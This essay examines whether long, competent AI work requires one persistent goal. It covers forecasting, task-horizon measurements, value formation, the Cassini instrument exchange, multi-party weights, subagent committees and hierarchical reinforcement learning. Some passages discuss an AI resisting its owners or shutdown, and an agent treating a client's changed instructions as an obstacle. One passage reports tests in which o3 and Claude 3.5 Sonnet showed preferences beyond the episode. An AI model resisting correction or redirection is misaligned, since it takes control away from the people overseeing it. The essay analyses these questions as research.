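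This matters because arguments about dangerous AI usually assume that people can't choose or check what the AI wants. The critics think the essay relies on a shift in the meaning of "wants". At first, the system "wants" an outcome in the sense that it keeps reaching it, but then its "wanting" something is taken to mean that it will resist its owners. Defenders reply that a system whose wants are set by its prompt still wants something, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question for later. That reply fairly defends the essay's title, which claims only a correlation. It doesn't defend the remark about shutting the system down, because an owner who can redirect the system with a sentence doesn't need to fight it.

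An AI may not even need a long-range motive to complete a long project. An AI could work for six months on one objective while a person rates each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve that objective. If the AI learned from these ratings, it might care only about the next one. Companies often work like this, with employees who want to please the boss this week and bosses who want to please theirs. Everyone in such a company wants something, but only a few people need to care where the company will be in ten years. The drawback is that a reviewer who looks at one hour of work may fail to recognise a brilliant first step. How much this reduces performance is still in dispute.

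Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* applies the idea to predictions by models that aim only to do well in ways somebody can check soon after they answer. Such a model has little incentive to try hard at a question that won't resolve for ten years. The paper proposes asking the model each year what it will predict the following year. Each new prediction determines the reward for the one before it, and the real outcome determines the reward for the last one.

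Let *Y* be the outcome, *F*ₜ the forecast in year *t*, and Eₜ the model's expectation given what it knows that year. If the scoring rule rewards honest averages, the model does best with

Fₜ = Eₜ[Fₜ₊₁] in every year but the last, and F_T = E_T[Y] in the last.

Your current estimate equals the average of the estimates you expect to hold later, so substituting each equation into the one before gives F₀ = E₀[Y]. The model therefore forecasts an outcome ten years away even though its objective at each step covers only the coming year. This works only if the model expects its final answer to be checked against reality. If it expects no check, it can get a perfect score with any number it expects to repeat every year.

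Forecasting is simpler than building a power station, where each step changes what is possible at the next. Some people think an AI could do the engineering piecemeal too. It would turn a specification into a design in one go, and human engineers would study the design, notice what they had left out of the specification, and ask for a new design. Others reply that nobody designs anything new without trying ideas and seeing them fail, and that this is the same persistent work of overcoming obstacles whether it happens in a workshop or in the designer's head. They may well be right, but the designer is working toward the goal in the current specification, and the next specification can set a different goal.

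### What longer tasks can and can't show

One reader of the essay predicted that AIs would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having goals that carry over from one situation to another. The reader gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that judges would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop, if the judges didn't know who wrote each book. If AIs could do this, the reader gave an 85% chance that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do it too. That makes about a 60% chance of both. A contest between novels could settle the first part. For the second, the reader suggested polling AI researchers on how much the system seemed to want things, but someone objected that the meaning of "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement.

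The record on the length of tasks is much clearer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds how often a model completes each one. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *k* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The weakness Soares started from has largely disappeared in software, and the forecast that AIs would learn to do long tasks was correct.

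These measurements don't test whether goals carry over from one task to the next, because each task has its own instructions and the model starts afresh every time. A long horizon is good evidence for Claim A, because it shows that a model can stay on course until a task is done. But a model with one lasting goal could have the same horizon as a model that takes its goal from the instructions.

A longer horizon isn't always evidence that a model keeps to its goal more reliably, either. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. The model succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, which falls to half after 69 steps if *p* is 99% and after 693 steps if *p* is 99.9%. This is the same formula as for the wandering agent, with *p* in place of 1 − *q*. Someone who sees only successes and failures can't tell whether a system loses its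 goal once in a hundred steps or makes an arithmetic mistake that often.

Careless execution was part of the trouble with older models. In one experiment, researchers varied the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier steps, and the model made more mistakes next when the record contained more errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The task stayed the same throughout, so this improvement didn't come from wanting the result more. Real projects allow recovery from mistakes, though, and that takes the skills Soares describes.

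### Coherent work without a coherent mind

A later debate on this disagreement began when a sceptic remarked that people do quite different things to become capable and to become coherent. They earn money, make powerful friends and study to get more done in the world, but take long walks or a long holiday to find out what they really want. Learning about the world and sorting out one's own motives compete for time, and people who devote their lives to inner harmony may accomplish little else. Others thought the contrast too sharp, because someone who spends the day in bed feeling miserable will do badly at almost any goal and so has a practical reason to put his mind in order.

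A defender of the persistence argument then changed the argument, saying that the need for coherence comes from tasks, not from minds (Claim A). The defender added that the longer and more varied a task is, the more the process that carries it out resembles an agent with the task as its goal. The sceptic accepted this for processes but denied that it follows for the minds that take part in them.

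For a language model, the mind in question is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same from one job to the next. The process is a run, meaning everything the model does between receiving a prompt and finishing the job. Write S(*r*, *g*) for "all the actions in run *r* serve goal *g*". The two claims about runs are then

A: for every *r* there is a *g* such that S(r, g);

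C: there is a *g* such that, for every *r*, S(r, g).

C implies A, but A doesn't imply C. Every pupil in a school has a mother, but they don't all have the same one.

The fourth and fifth steps of the persistence argument are meant to close this gap. The fourth, about general habits, is plausible for a model because every run uses the same weights. The fifth treats a change of context as one more surprise. But if a model finishes planning a bridge and then receives a prompt about a demolition, the prompt starts a new run with its own goal and doesn't interrupt the first. The habits carry over because they are in the weights. The fifth step works only if the goal is in the weights too, and the first four steps give no reason to think it is.

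The step looks better when the change comes in the middle of a run. Halfway through the planning, the client writes that she now wants the old bridge demolished and no new one built. An agent that took the bridge as its target would treat her message as an obstacle, while one that took its target to be whatever the client wants would treat it as its next instruction. Both agents would have handled a flood or a bankrupt supplier equally well, so she can't tell from her experience up to that point which one she has hired.

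If the obliging agent's one objective in every context were to carry out instructions, it would rank ten completed tasks above one, so it would look for more tasks or persuade people to give it some. The sceptic in the debate says that models rarely do this, and that in each run a model mostly just tries to complete the instructions it has. Another participant disagreed, citing controlled tests on two older models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He said that obedience and confusion couldn't explain everything the models did, and that they also had preferences about what happened after the episode ended.

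If he is right, training gave those models something besides general skill. One of Soares's critics also expects this, arguing that a system that earns high reward in many contexts is likely to end up wanting reward, or something correlated with it, in all of them. But that argument depends on the variety of the training, so it would apply equally to a model trained only on short tasks.

Developers can also join the runs together. An agent that keeps its memory for a year and learns from its work is more like one employee than a series of temporary staff, and a new job would reach it while it was busy with other work. The sceptic doubts that anyone needs to build agents this way, and thinks an agent running for much longer than it did in training is as likely to become muddled as single-minded. Others answer that AI companies are openly working on models that keep learning.

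### From many drives to one goal

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen argues that useful superhuman ability requires goal-directedness, because a system can't handle new obstacles unless it chooses its actions for the outcome it expects from them. A commenter suggests that the goals could still depend on the context, and the reply is that such goals are unstable. For example, a person who goes after ice cream whenever he sees it is worse at everything else, and will try to cure himself. Similarly, a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays won't pick up free money that day, and will be annoyed about it on Wednesday.

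Both of these people already have wants that last more than a day. The second man is annoyed on Wednesday because he has a use for the money he left on the pavement. A model whose run ends on Tuesday can't be annoyed on Wednesday, because it is no longer running. According to the answer to the suggestion, competent research also needs some long-term goals, which give the researcher a reason to combine or remove the short-lived ones. This is true for as long as the research lasts.

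*Value Formation* tries to explain how an agent could acquire a lasting goal when it started with only a bundle of habits. Its imaginary agent begins with heuristics, each of which looks at one part of the agent's picture of the world and recommends an action. The process that trains it makes small improvements and never looks ahead. When the world becomes too varied for fixed heuristics, training adds a general-purpose search, which takes the picture of the world, *M*, and a target, *G*, and returns the actions that would bring the one as close as possible to the other:

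search(M, G) → actions.

Training can't set *G* to whatever it rewards, because the agent may have no concept of that yet, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. If the search took over at once, the agent would also lose the skills stored in its heuristics, which it can use but can't explain. So at first the heuristics set the targets and the search finds ways to reach them. The search does this better with a model of what the heuristics are for, so it begins to build one.

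Suppose a hunter camping in a strange forest becomes alert when he hears something crunch at night. He reasons that this reaction protects him from ambush. Now he can watch for unfamiliar smells and moving grass, camp away from noisy waterfalls, and teach his children to do the same. The goal of avoiding ambushes is useful even in places where crunching noises don't signal danger. He can then treat that goal as a clue to a wider one, such as staying alive, which may in turn be a clue to a still wider goal. At the end of this process, which *Value Formation* calls value compilation, he has turned all his drives into one goal.

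*Value Formation* gives several reasons to expect the process to end in a single goal. An agent whose drives take turns controlling it will undo its own work. It will also be slow to act, because it has to go through its drives and resolve the conflicts between them, and a rival can attack it and take its food in the meantime. A single goal still applies in unfamiliar surroundings, where many old habits don't. Training may also push the drives to unify, since together they are a fairly good guide to what training rewards, while each alone is a poor one.

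A similar essay, *Value systematization*, points to how a single explanation can unify many beliefs. Evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour through traits that increased genetic fitness, and a hidden motive may explain a person's odd conduct. A good theory leaves the old observations unchanged, but a hunter who decides that his drives were all about survival may start to overrule the ones that don't fit, such as a love of singing, and he may not want to do that.

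Most of the benefit of compilation comes early. The hunter becomes safer in every forest once he works out that crunching noises mean ambushes, but merging his fear of ambush with his love of singing would make him neither safer nor a better singer. Defenders of compilation accept that some drives won't merge, but they think an agent that wants both diamonds and ice cream will settle on an exchange rate and maximise the weighted sum. This is the resource argument again, and it still depends on the agent counting the results from different contexts towards the same totals.

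Another of their arguments is about which drives survive. A drive that looks ahead can take precautions against one that doesn't. One man in the debate knew that if he took his phone to bed he would be reading Twitter at midnight, which by day he thought was stupid, so he started leaving the phone outside his bedroom. If this keeps happening, and the far-sighted drives also make deals with one another, they should eventually control the whole mind. But the man's precaution worked only because his daytime self controlled where the phone would be at midnight. A model's run on Monday has no such control over its run on Tuesday unless it can leave notes, change the prompt or influence the training.

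Shard theory, an account of how people and trained networks form values, starts from similar drives and leaves them as they are. It calls each context-activated influence on decisions a shard. A toddler who has often enjoyed juice develops a shard that, at the sight of a juice pouch, favours plans that end with juice. Other shards favour other plans, and what the toddler does depends on how strong each one is. The theory also allows for general-purpose search. A shard can use the search when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, and store the result for next time, without handing over control. *Value Formation* expects the search to end up controlling the drives, whereas in shard theory it can remain their tool.

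Some human desires do seem to come and go in this way. One participant in the debate about Soares's essay compared them to a business that makes apple pies. It forms when pies sell for more than the apples and labour cost, and closes without a struggle when they don't. She enjoys going outdoors every day for its own sake, but the desire doesn't lead her to protect it from change. Someone else replied that the business's owners wanted money all along, and that this desire does persist. She answered that her liking for the outdoors feels like more than a means to something else, even though it changes when it stops being worthwhile.

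One defender of compilation pointed out that people can be perfectly coherent for the length of a chess game, and asked why a structure like that couldn't come to govern everything a person does. The sceptic agreed that it could, but saw no reason to expect it from training that doesn't aim at it. Training and surroundings strengthen some drives and weaken others, so the outcome doesn't depend only on how the drives compete within a mind. The surroundings may reward only quick results. A drive with a long-term plan may interfere with the other drives, which then jointly suppress it. People also tend to distrust anyone who pursues a distant goal without scruples about how he acts in the meantime, and may refuse to work with him long before he reaches it.

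## Instruments on a spacecraft: one price without one objective

Separate organisations often have to share resources while pursuing different goals. Cassini, the NASA spacecraft that left for Saturn in October 1997, carried instruments from many scientific teams, each led by a principal investigator who was responsible for the result. The dust detector team wanted good data about dust and had no stake in the camera. But every kilogram or watt that one instrument used was unavailable to the others.

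Managers usually deal with this by keeping a reserve. The economist Robin Hanson, who as a graduate student ran the alternative used on Cassini, wrote in a 1999 email that managers hold back perhaps 10% of each resource and give it out at the last minute to the teams that look most desperate, so nobody has much reason to plan well. Cassini's project scientist, Matson, similarly complains in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (2010) that teams learn to hide whatever they haven't used, and that a team that declares itself bankrupt early does better than one that struggles on. Cassini's managers would have found it hard to check such claims because, for about half a dozen of the instruments, all the world's experts already worked on the payload.

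Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994) explain in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management* that managers need facts only the teams know in order to divide resources well, but the teams have reasons to misreport them. The economists proposed a computerised exchange and tested versions of it in laboratory experiments, where results varied with the trading rules. The Cassini project adopted one of the exchanges.

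### The Cassini resource exchange

The project began by negotiating a delivery contract with each principal investigator and asking experts to confirm that the investigator's team could meet it. It then gave the teams the entire reserve, about 15%. From then on, a team that ran short had to trade, and it could trade money in a given budget year, mass, electrical power, and the rate at which its instrument could send data to the spacecraft.

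According to Matson, teams reported all offers and trades electronically. Trading was voluntary and trades could not be appealed, though three senior managers could veto them. Any instrument that arrived on time and within its resources was certain to fly, whereas managers on other projects sometimes dropped an instrument to rebuild their reserve.

Wessen and Porter (2013) give an example of a three-team trade in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*. Team A gives mass to team B, B gives money to team C, and C gives power to A. No two of the teams need to be able to swap directly, so a broker and some software helped to find such chains. A team with spare money could also lend it to another team for a year and earn interest. Spare mass would be worth nothing after launch, so its owner had a reason to sell it while another team could still use it.

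Wessen and Porter report that the twelve teams in the exchange kept the cost of the payload within 1% of the first estimates, and that the payload ended up 7% lighter than the teams had proposed. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* (2011) puts the cost growth at 0.9%. Matson says that all 18 instruments flew to Saturn, a count that includes those on the Huygens probe that Cassini carried.

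A doctoral thesis, *On System Engineering a Barter-Based Re-Allocation of Space System Key Development Resources*, compares two projects that used barter, Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra, with 26 sets of NASA instruments whose managers reallocated resources by expert judgement. Costs fell by an average of 1.55% in the barter projects and grew by an average of 73.77% in the others.

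However, two projects are very few, and their managers chose barter rather than having it assigned at random. Wessen and Porter say that other managers considered a market and decided the time wasn't right. Wessen writes in *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems* that an earlier plan, from 1991, to allocate time on NASA's deep-space antennas this way never got past the experimental stage. The thesis also simulates 300 further projects, in which costs fell by 3.365% on average. But Wessen checked the simulation against Cassini, so the runs can't show whether Cassini was typical.

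Cassini made other changes besides letting teams trade. The teams got their reserve at the start, knew that no more was coming, and were guaranteed a flight if they kept to their contracts. Those terms might have held down costs even without trading.

### Where the common price comes from

Suppose the camera team would have to spend $300,000 to make its instrument a kilogram lighter, while the dust team could do the same for $100,000. If the dust team removes a kilogram and sells that part of its mass allowance to the camera team for $200,000, each team is $100,000 better off. The dust team has now made its cheapest cut, so its next kilogram will cost more to remove. The camera team has avoided its most expensive cut, so it will pay less for another kilogram. The teams stop trading when these two amounts are equal.

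Trade can therefore give every team the same exchange rate between money and mass, as Claim B requires, even though no team cares about another's science and no manager has set a price. The totals for cost and mass can't show how close the teams' rates came on Cassini. A veto, or a part that can't be made slightly lighter, would leave the teams with different rates.

As in the hospital budget, a Pareto-efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum, but here the sum is of several parties' aims. This result doesn't require diminishing returns if the parties are willing to use lotteries, which make any blend of two outcomes possible. For example, if only one of two teams can have the last socket on the spacecraft, a coin toss gives each team a 50% chance of getting it.

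For Robert, the weights described how much he cared about different patients. The weights for a group can come from somewhere else. Imagine two teams that share 10 kilograms and 10 watts. A team with *m* kilograms and *p* watts gets ln *m* + ln *p* from its own instrument and nothing from the other team's. Team 1 starts with 8 kilograms and 4 watts, and team 2 with 2 kilograms and 6 watts. At a price of one watt per kilogram, team 1 sells 2 kilograms for 2 watts. It then has 6 of each, and team 2 has 4 of each. No other division is better for both, and this one maximises

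0.6 · (ln m₁ + ln p₁) + 0.4 · (ln m₂ + ln p₂).

If team 1 starts with 2 fewer watts and team 2 with 2 more, the price is still one watt per kilogram, but after trading each team has 5 of everything, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The teams' aims are the same as before, so the weights changed only because the starting shares did.

The outcome also depends on bargaining. If the teams haggle instead of accepting a going price, then from the first starting point team 1 could end up with anything from about 5.7 to about 6.5 of each resource, because both teams gain everywhere in that range. Its weight could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.65. None of these weights has to reflect anyone's opinion about whose science matters more. They also depend on the scale we use to score success. If we double all of team 1's scores, we have to halve its weight relative to team 2's to describe the same outcome.

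Wessen and Porter discuss the starting shares as a practical problem. In another kind of market, users first bid for a resource with tokens. The managers could give everyone the same number of tokens, or go by past budgets or past use, but Wessen and Porter say that none of these methods is perfect. The choice will influence the final weights. The next mission will have other contracts and other shares, so a team that had a weight of 0.6 on this one can't expect the same weight again.

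One price also covers only what people can trade. The Cassini teams traded four resources, but not the risk of failure. A team could in principle save mass by accepting a slightly less reliable part, without compensating the other teams for the extra risk to the mission. In *A proposal for including technical failure risk in market-based resource reallocation*, Guikema (2007) suggested making that risk a fifth thing to trade.

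### When the weights should move

So far each set of weights has lasted for a whole project. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that the weights must stay fixed to avoid waste when the people an agent serves have the same beliefs, but not in general when their beliefs differ. With the same beliefs, an agent that changed its weights halfway would trade at two rates and waste something.

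Suppose two teams must agree today how to divide ten hours on an antenna tomorrow. Team 1 puts the chance of rain at 90%, and team 2 puts it at 10%. Rain makes no difference to what either team can do with an hour. The teams start with equal weights, and the agreement multiplies each team's weight by the probability that the team gave to the weather that actually came. After rain, the ratio is

(0.5 × 0.9) : (0.5 × 0.1) = 9 : 1.

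After a dry day, the weights are 1 to 9. If *x* hours are worth ln *x* to each team, team 1 gets nine hours when it rains and one hour when it doesn't, and team 2 gets the reverse. Team 1 expects 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln 1, or about 1.98, which is as good as a guaranteed 7.2 hours. Team 2 expects the same. An even split would give each team 5 hours, so both prefer the agreement that depends on the weather.

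In general, if party *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ, its weight after a series of observations is proportional to

wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations so far, given the actions taken).

A second rainy day with the same two forecasts would raise the ratio to 81 to 1, and a dry day after a rainy one would return it to 1 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for updating beliefs, but here it settles what is in effect a bet between the teams. The agreement gives the winner more hours, even though nobody has learned that team 1's research is more valuable.

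Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from half a cake. A robot that looked at the cake and then applied fixed weights couldn't achieve this. With equal weights, it would cut the cake in half whatever the colour, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If it gave Alice more than twice Bob's weight, it would give her the whole cake whatever the colour. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the result reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

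Such a bet benefits both parties only according to their own forecasts. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the antenna agreement is worth no more to either team than a guaranteed 3 hours, and an even split would have been better for both. The teams should therefore ask a meteorologist for a forecast before they agree to the bet. Critch and Russell partly allow for this by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also point out that such a contract works only if the parties keep honouring it after the bets are settled, when the loser has a reason to break it. They were writing about shared AI systems, and hoped that countries able to agree on how to run one together would be less likely to race each other to build their own.

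The antenna agreement doesn't have a context-invariant objective. Nine hours for team 1 and one for team 2 counts as better than an even split after rain, but much worse after a dry day. The hours are the same to the teams in either case, though one could call nine hours after rain a different outcome from nine hours after sunshine. The plan they made beforehand stays fixed, and it maximises an equally weighted sum of what each team expected by its own forecast. Requiring the robot or the antenna schedule to apply one ranking in all weathers would make both parties worse off, as they see it.

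### Does the group become one agent?

Even if the weights change, someone might see the teams as parts of one larger agent whose aims are the weighted sum of theirs. People who started from the same model have disagreed about whether such a group really behaves as one agent.

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a committee of two choosing a pizza, where each member can veto any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they will add either topping to a plain pizza but won't swap either topping for the other. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, with the kind of gap that Thornley describes.

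Nobody can use this gap to take the committee's money. Every change it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of changes can leave it with its original pizza and a penny less. Wentworth also argues that, conversely, any loop-free preferences over a finite number of options can be represented by a committee whose members all have vetoes. The number of members needed depends on how the options are ordered.

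He applies this to financial markets. Traders exploit any obvious waste, but he argues that the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because what it does depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, and that division depends on their earlier trades. The traders would never agree to redistribute their wealth for no return. In the Cassini exchange, too, two teams that began with the same resources could end up with different weights, depending on the deals they happened to make, and afterwards neither would agree to move to the other result.

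Four years after that essay, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such a committee does waste something, because its members could gain by signing a contract. Their example includes three pizzas. David gives anchovy 3 points, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

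Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and they will get one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes in force, they keep what they have, so David averages 2 points and John 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John 2. They eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

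The numbers don't usually work out so neatly. If the pair started with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes would cost David a quarter of a point on average. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract when it is signed. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one in three. They still get anchovy three times in four, with pepperoni the rest of the time, and both gain a quarter of a point.

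This kind of trick works whenever a group prefers B to A but can't rank a third option, C, against either. Once the members have signed every contract that helps, no such gaps remain in the group's preferences, and a single utility function describes its behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with these gaps has a reason to become a single maximiser. If they are right, an agent with the preferential gaps that Thornley defends would have the same reason to remove them.

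The argument requires that contracts be free to write and possible to enforce, and that the members agree on how to share the gain. The members must also look ahead when they sign, although in the simple version they accept or refuse each pizza without thinking about later offers. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution might look ahead for them, or that the members could rank pizzas by what they might later be traded for. The value of a pizza then changes as time runs out, and the contract has to set a policy instead of one fixed ranking. Private information is another obstacle. The Cassini managers brought in the exchange because teams had reasons to exaggerate their needs, and two teams that exaggerate can miss a deal that would have helped both.

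The members must also agree about which offers are likely to come. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument when they don't. But Critch and Russell analyse contracts that include such bets, and the efficient weights on the members' preferences in those contracts change with events. Such a group could take every gain available to it and still rank pizzas differently on rainy and dry days.

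Much of the disagreement is about how efficient we should expect real groups to be. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards. A group meets the weaker standard if nobody can pump money out of it, and a committee with vetoes already meets it. A group meets the stronger standard if it never passes up a guaranteed gain, which also requires contracts. The character who speaks for Wentworth's earlier view thinks the stronger standard is met much more rarely, while the other expects any market with competent enough participants to meet it. Cassini had competent participants, a broker and software for finding trades, but still left risk without a price, so the first character seems closer to the truth about groups of people.

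If a group did sign every contract that would help, its members would act together like an agent with one objective, but only while the contracts lasted and only over what they covered. John would still like pepperoni best when he ate alone. A different pizza at the start could have led to a different contract, and the same contract could have given the pair a different ranking if the lottery had come out differently. The members got their common ranking by dealing efficiently with each other, so they can't have needed it beforehand to be efficient. To hold one ranking in everything they did together, as in Claim C, they would need a contract that covered all of it in advance.

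The Cassini teams' contracts covered building the instruments. At launch, spare kilograms lost their value, and the teams had to start working out together how to use the spacecraft. Matson says the goodwill from years of trading helped them then. But none of those trades had settled how many hours of an orbit the camera should get.

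## A robot with subtasks: what hierarchical planners give up

The Cassini teams already had different aims when NASA assigned them to one spacecraft, but a programmer may give a robot's parts different aims on purpose, so that each part has an easier problem to solve. This is the idea behind hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part might learn to drive to any address while another chooses the address. Researchers can calculate what the robot loses when each part is optimized without regard to the overall task.

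In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. The programmer describes the problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and the reward R(s′ | s, a) for that step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Under the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

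V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′ | s, a) + V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A state is worth the next reward plus the value of the state that follows, provided the agent picks the best action.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) uses the example of a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move one square in any of four directions, pick up the passenger or drop her off. It loses 1 point for each action and earns 20 for a delivery. The problem has 500 states, one for each combination of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the four places or the taxi) and the destination.

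A flat learner, which has no subtasks, has to learn the value of six actions in each of the 500 states. In MAXQ, Dietterich's method, the programmer first divides the task into subtasks. Navigate drives to a given place. Get calls Navigate and then picks the passenger up, and Put calls Navigate and then puts her down. Root, the whole task, calls Get and then Put. Each subtask has its own end condition and its own list of permitted actions, which can include other subtasks. It can also have a pseudo-reward, which gives extra points for ending in one way rather than another and counts only inside that subtask.

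Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and she wants to go to a place seven moves from where she is waiting. The taxi needs one move to reach her, one action to pick her up, seven moves to drive and one action to put her down. That costs 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ builds up the same number in pieces. If subtask *i* calls action or subtask *a* in state *s*, the value of doing so is

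Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Here V(a, s) is the reward expected while *a* runs, and C, the completion function, is the reward expected from then until *i* ends. The move north earns −1. Navigate has then finished, so its completion value is 0. Get still has to pick the passenger up, which adds −1, and Root still has to deliver her, which adds 20 − 8 = 12. The total is

−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

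Only the 12 depends on where the passenger is going, so Navigate can find the shortest way to her without that information.

### The nearest door

A hierarchical policy is a set of policies, one for each subtask. Dietterich calls it hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the programmer's hierarchy gets more reward over the whole task. He calls it recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ learns a recursively optimal policy, which may not be hierarchically optimal.

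His example of the difference is a maze with two rooms connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left room, has to reach a goal in the right one, and loses 1 point with each move. One subtask is to leave the left room, and another is to reach the goal from the right room. The robot needs two more moves to reach the goal from just beyond the upper door and six from just beyond the lower door, so the rest of the task scores −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower. But the exit subtask gives the same pseudo-reward, 0, at both doors, so the robot takes the nearer one.

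If the robot is three moves from the lower door and five from the upper, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal after 3 + 6 = 9 moves. The upper door would have taken 5 + 2 = 7 moves. The robot completes each subtask in as few moves as possible, but its whole route is two moves longer than necessary.

There is a limit to this waste. Let d(e) be the number of moves to exit *e*, and v(e) the value of that exit to the whole task. If the subtask takes the nearest exit, *n*, when the best one is *b*, the robot loses

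[v(b) − d(b)] − [v(n) − d(n)] = [v(b) − v(n)] − [d(b) − d(n)].

The last bracket can't be negative, because *n* is the nearest exit, so the loss is at most v(b) − v(n), which is 4 moves in the maze. If a task passes through *k* such subtasks, and the exits of each differ in value by at most *D*, the total loss is at most *kD*.

The programmer can remove the loss by setting the pseudo-rewards at the doors to −2 and −6. The exit subtask then accounts for both the walk to each door and what comes after it, so the robot takes a shortest route from every square. But finding those two values requires solving the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, recalculates each door's value from the solution, and repeats. It converges on the best policy that fits the hierarchy, but it has to solve the problem many times, which isn't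 always quicker than solving it once without subtasks.

A badly chosen end condition can do much more damage than a missing door value. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room, since the first subtask also ends when the robot leaves its room. From most squares in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot finishes the subtask sooner by walking back into the left room. The exit subtask then sends it to the right room again, and the loop repeats forever. Each trip wastes only a few moves, but *k* has no limit, so the total loss has no limit either. Root uses the real reward, but it can't break the loop because it can only choose between these two subtasks.

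Dietterich's remedy is to count only the goal as success and give any other ending a large penalty, such as −100. He had to take similar care in a bigger maze, where the robot would otherwise have learned to leave a hallway by stepping back into the intersection it had just come from, since that was the easiest way to finish the subtask.

### What the robot gains by ignoring context

Accepting these risks lets the robot reuse a subtask within many larger tasks. The taxi learns Navigate once and uses it both to fetch passengers and to deliver them. If the best way to drive to a place depended on the reason for going there, the taxi would have to learn the route separately for each reason.

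It also has less to learn. In a companion paper, *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich points out that people deciding how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen don't need to think about where their car is. Leaving irrelevant facts out of a subtask is called state abstraction. Navigate needs only the taxi's square and its target, so it stores 400 completion values instead of 8,000. With abstraction, MAXQ stores 632 values for the whole taxi task, compared with 3,000 for a flat learner and 14,000 for MAXQ without abstraction.

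These savings depend on keeping information out of the subtask, and in the two-room maze the missing information causes the waste. If the goal is sometimes at the top of the right room and sometimes at the bottom, the best door changes with it. For the door values to always be correct, the exit subtask would have to include the goal's location and learn a different policy for each location. Dietterich suggests that a subtask without this information could learn average values instead. If the doors are worth −2 and −6 half the time, and −6 and −2 the other half, both average −4. The nearest door is then the best choice for a subtask that doesn't include the goal's location.

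Dietterich tested the trade-off on a harder version of the taxi problem. The taxi sometimes slid sideways, and the passenger had a 30% chance of changing her destination just after setting off. MAXQ with state abstraction reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps. The flat learner took roughly twice as long to match it, but eventually did better. Once the hierarchical taxi had called Navigate for the old address, it drove all the way there before responding to the passenger's change of destination.

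Abstraction isn't always possible. In the maze with hallways, every feature of the state mattered, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values, while a flat learner needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster.

### When to drop a subtask

The taxi can avoid the wasted drive without any change to Navigate if Root chooses again after every move. At first, Dietterich trained the taxi to finish its subtasks, then gradually shortened the time before control returned to Root. With this change, the taxi reached the true optimum.

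The same change helps in a navigation problem by Leslie Kaelbling, where the subtasks lead from one landmark to another. On one trip, a route through the landmarks would take 18 moves, while the shortest route takes 10. An agent that can choose again along the way usually turns towards the next landmark before it reaches the current one. In Dietterich's experiments on this problem, the hierarchical agent's routes ended up only about one move longer on average than the flat learner's.

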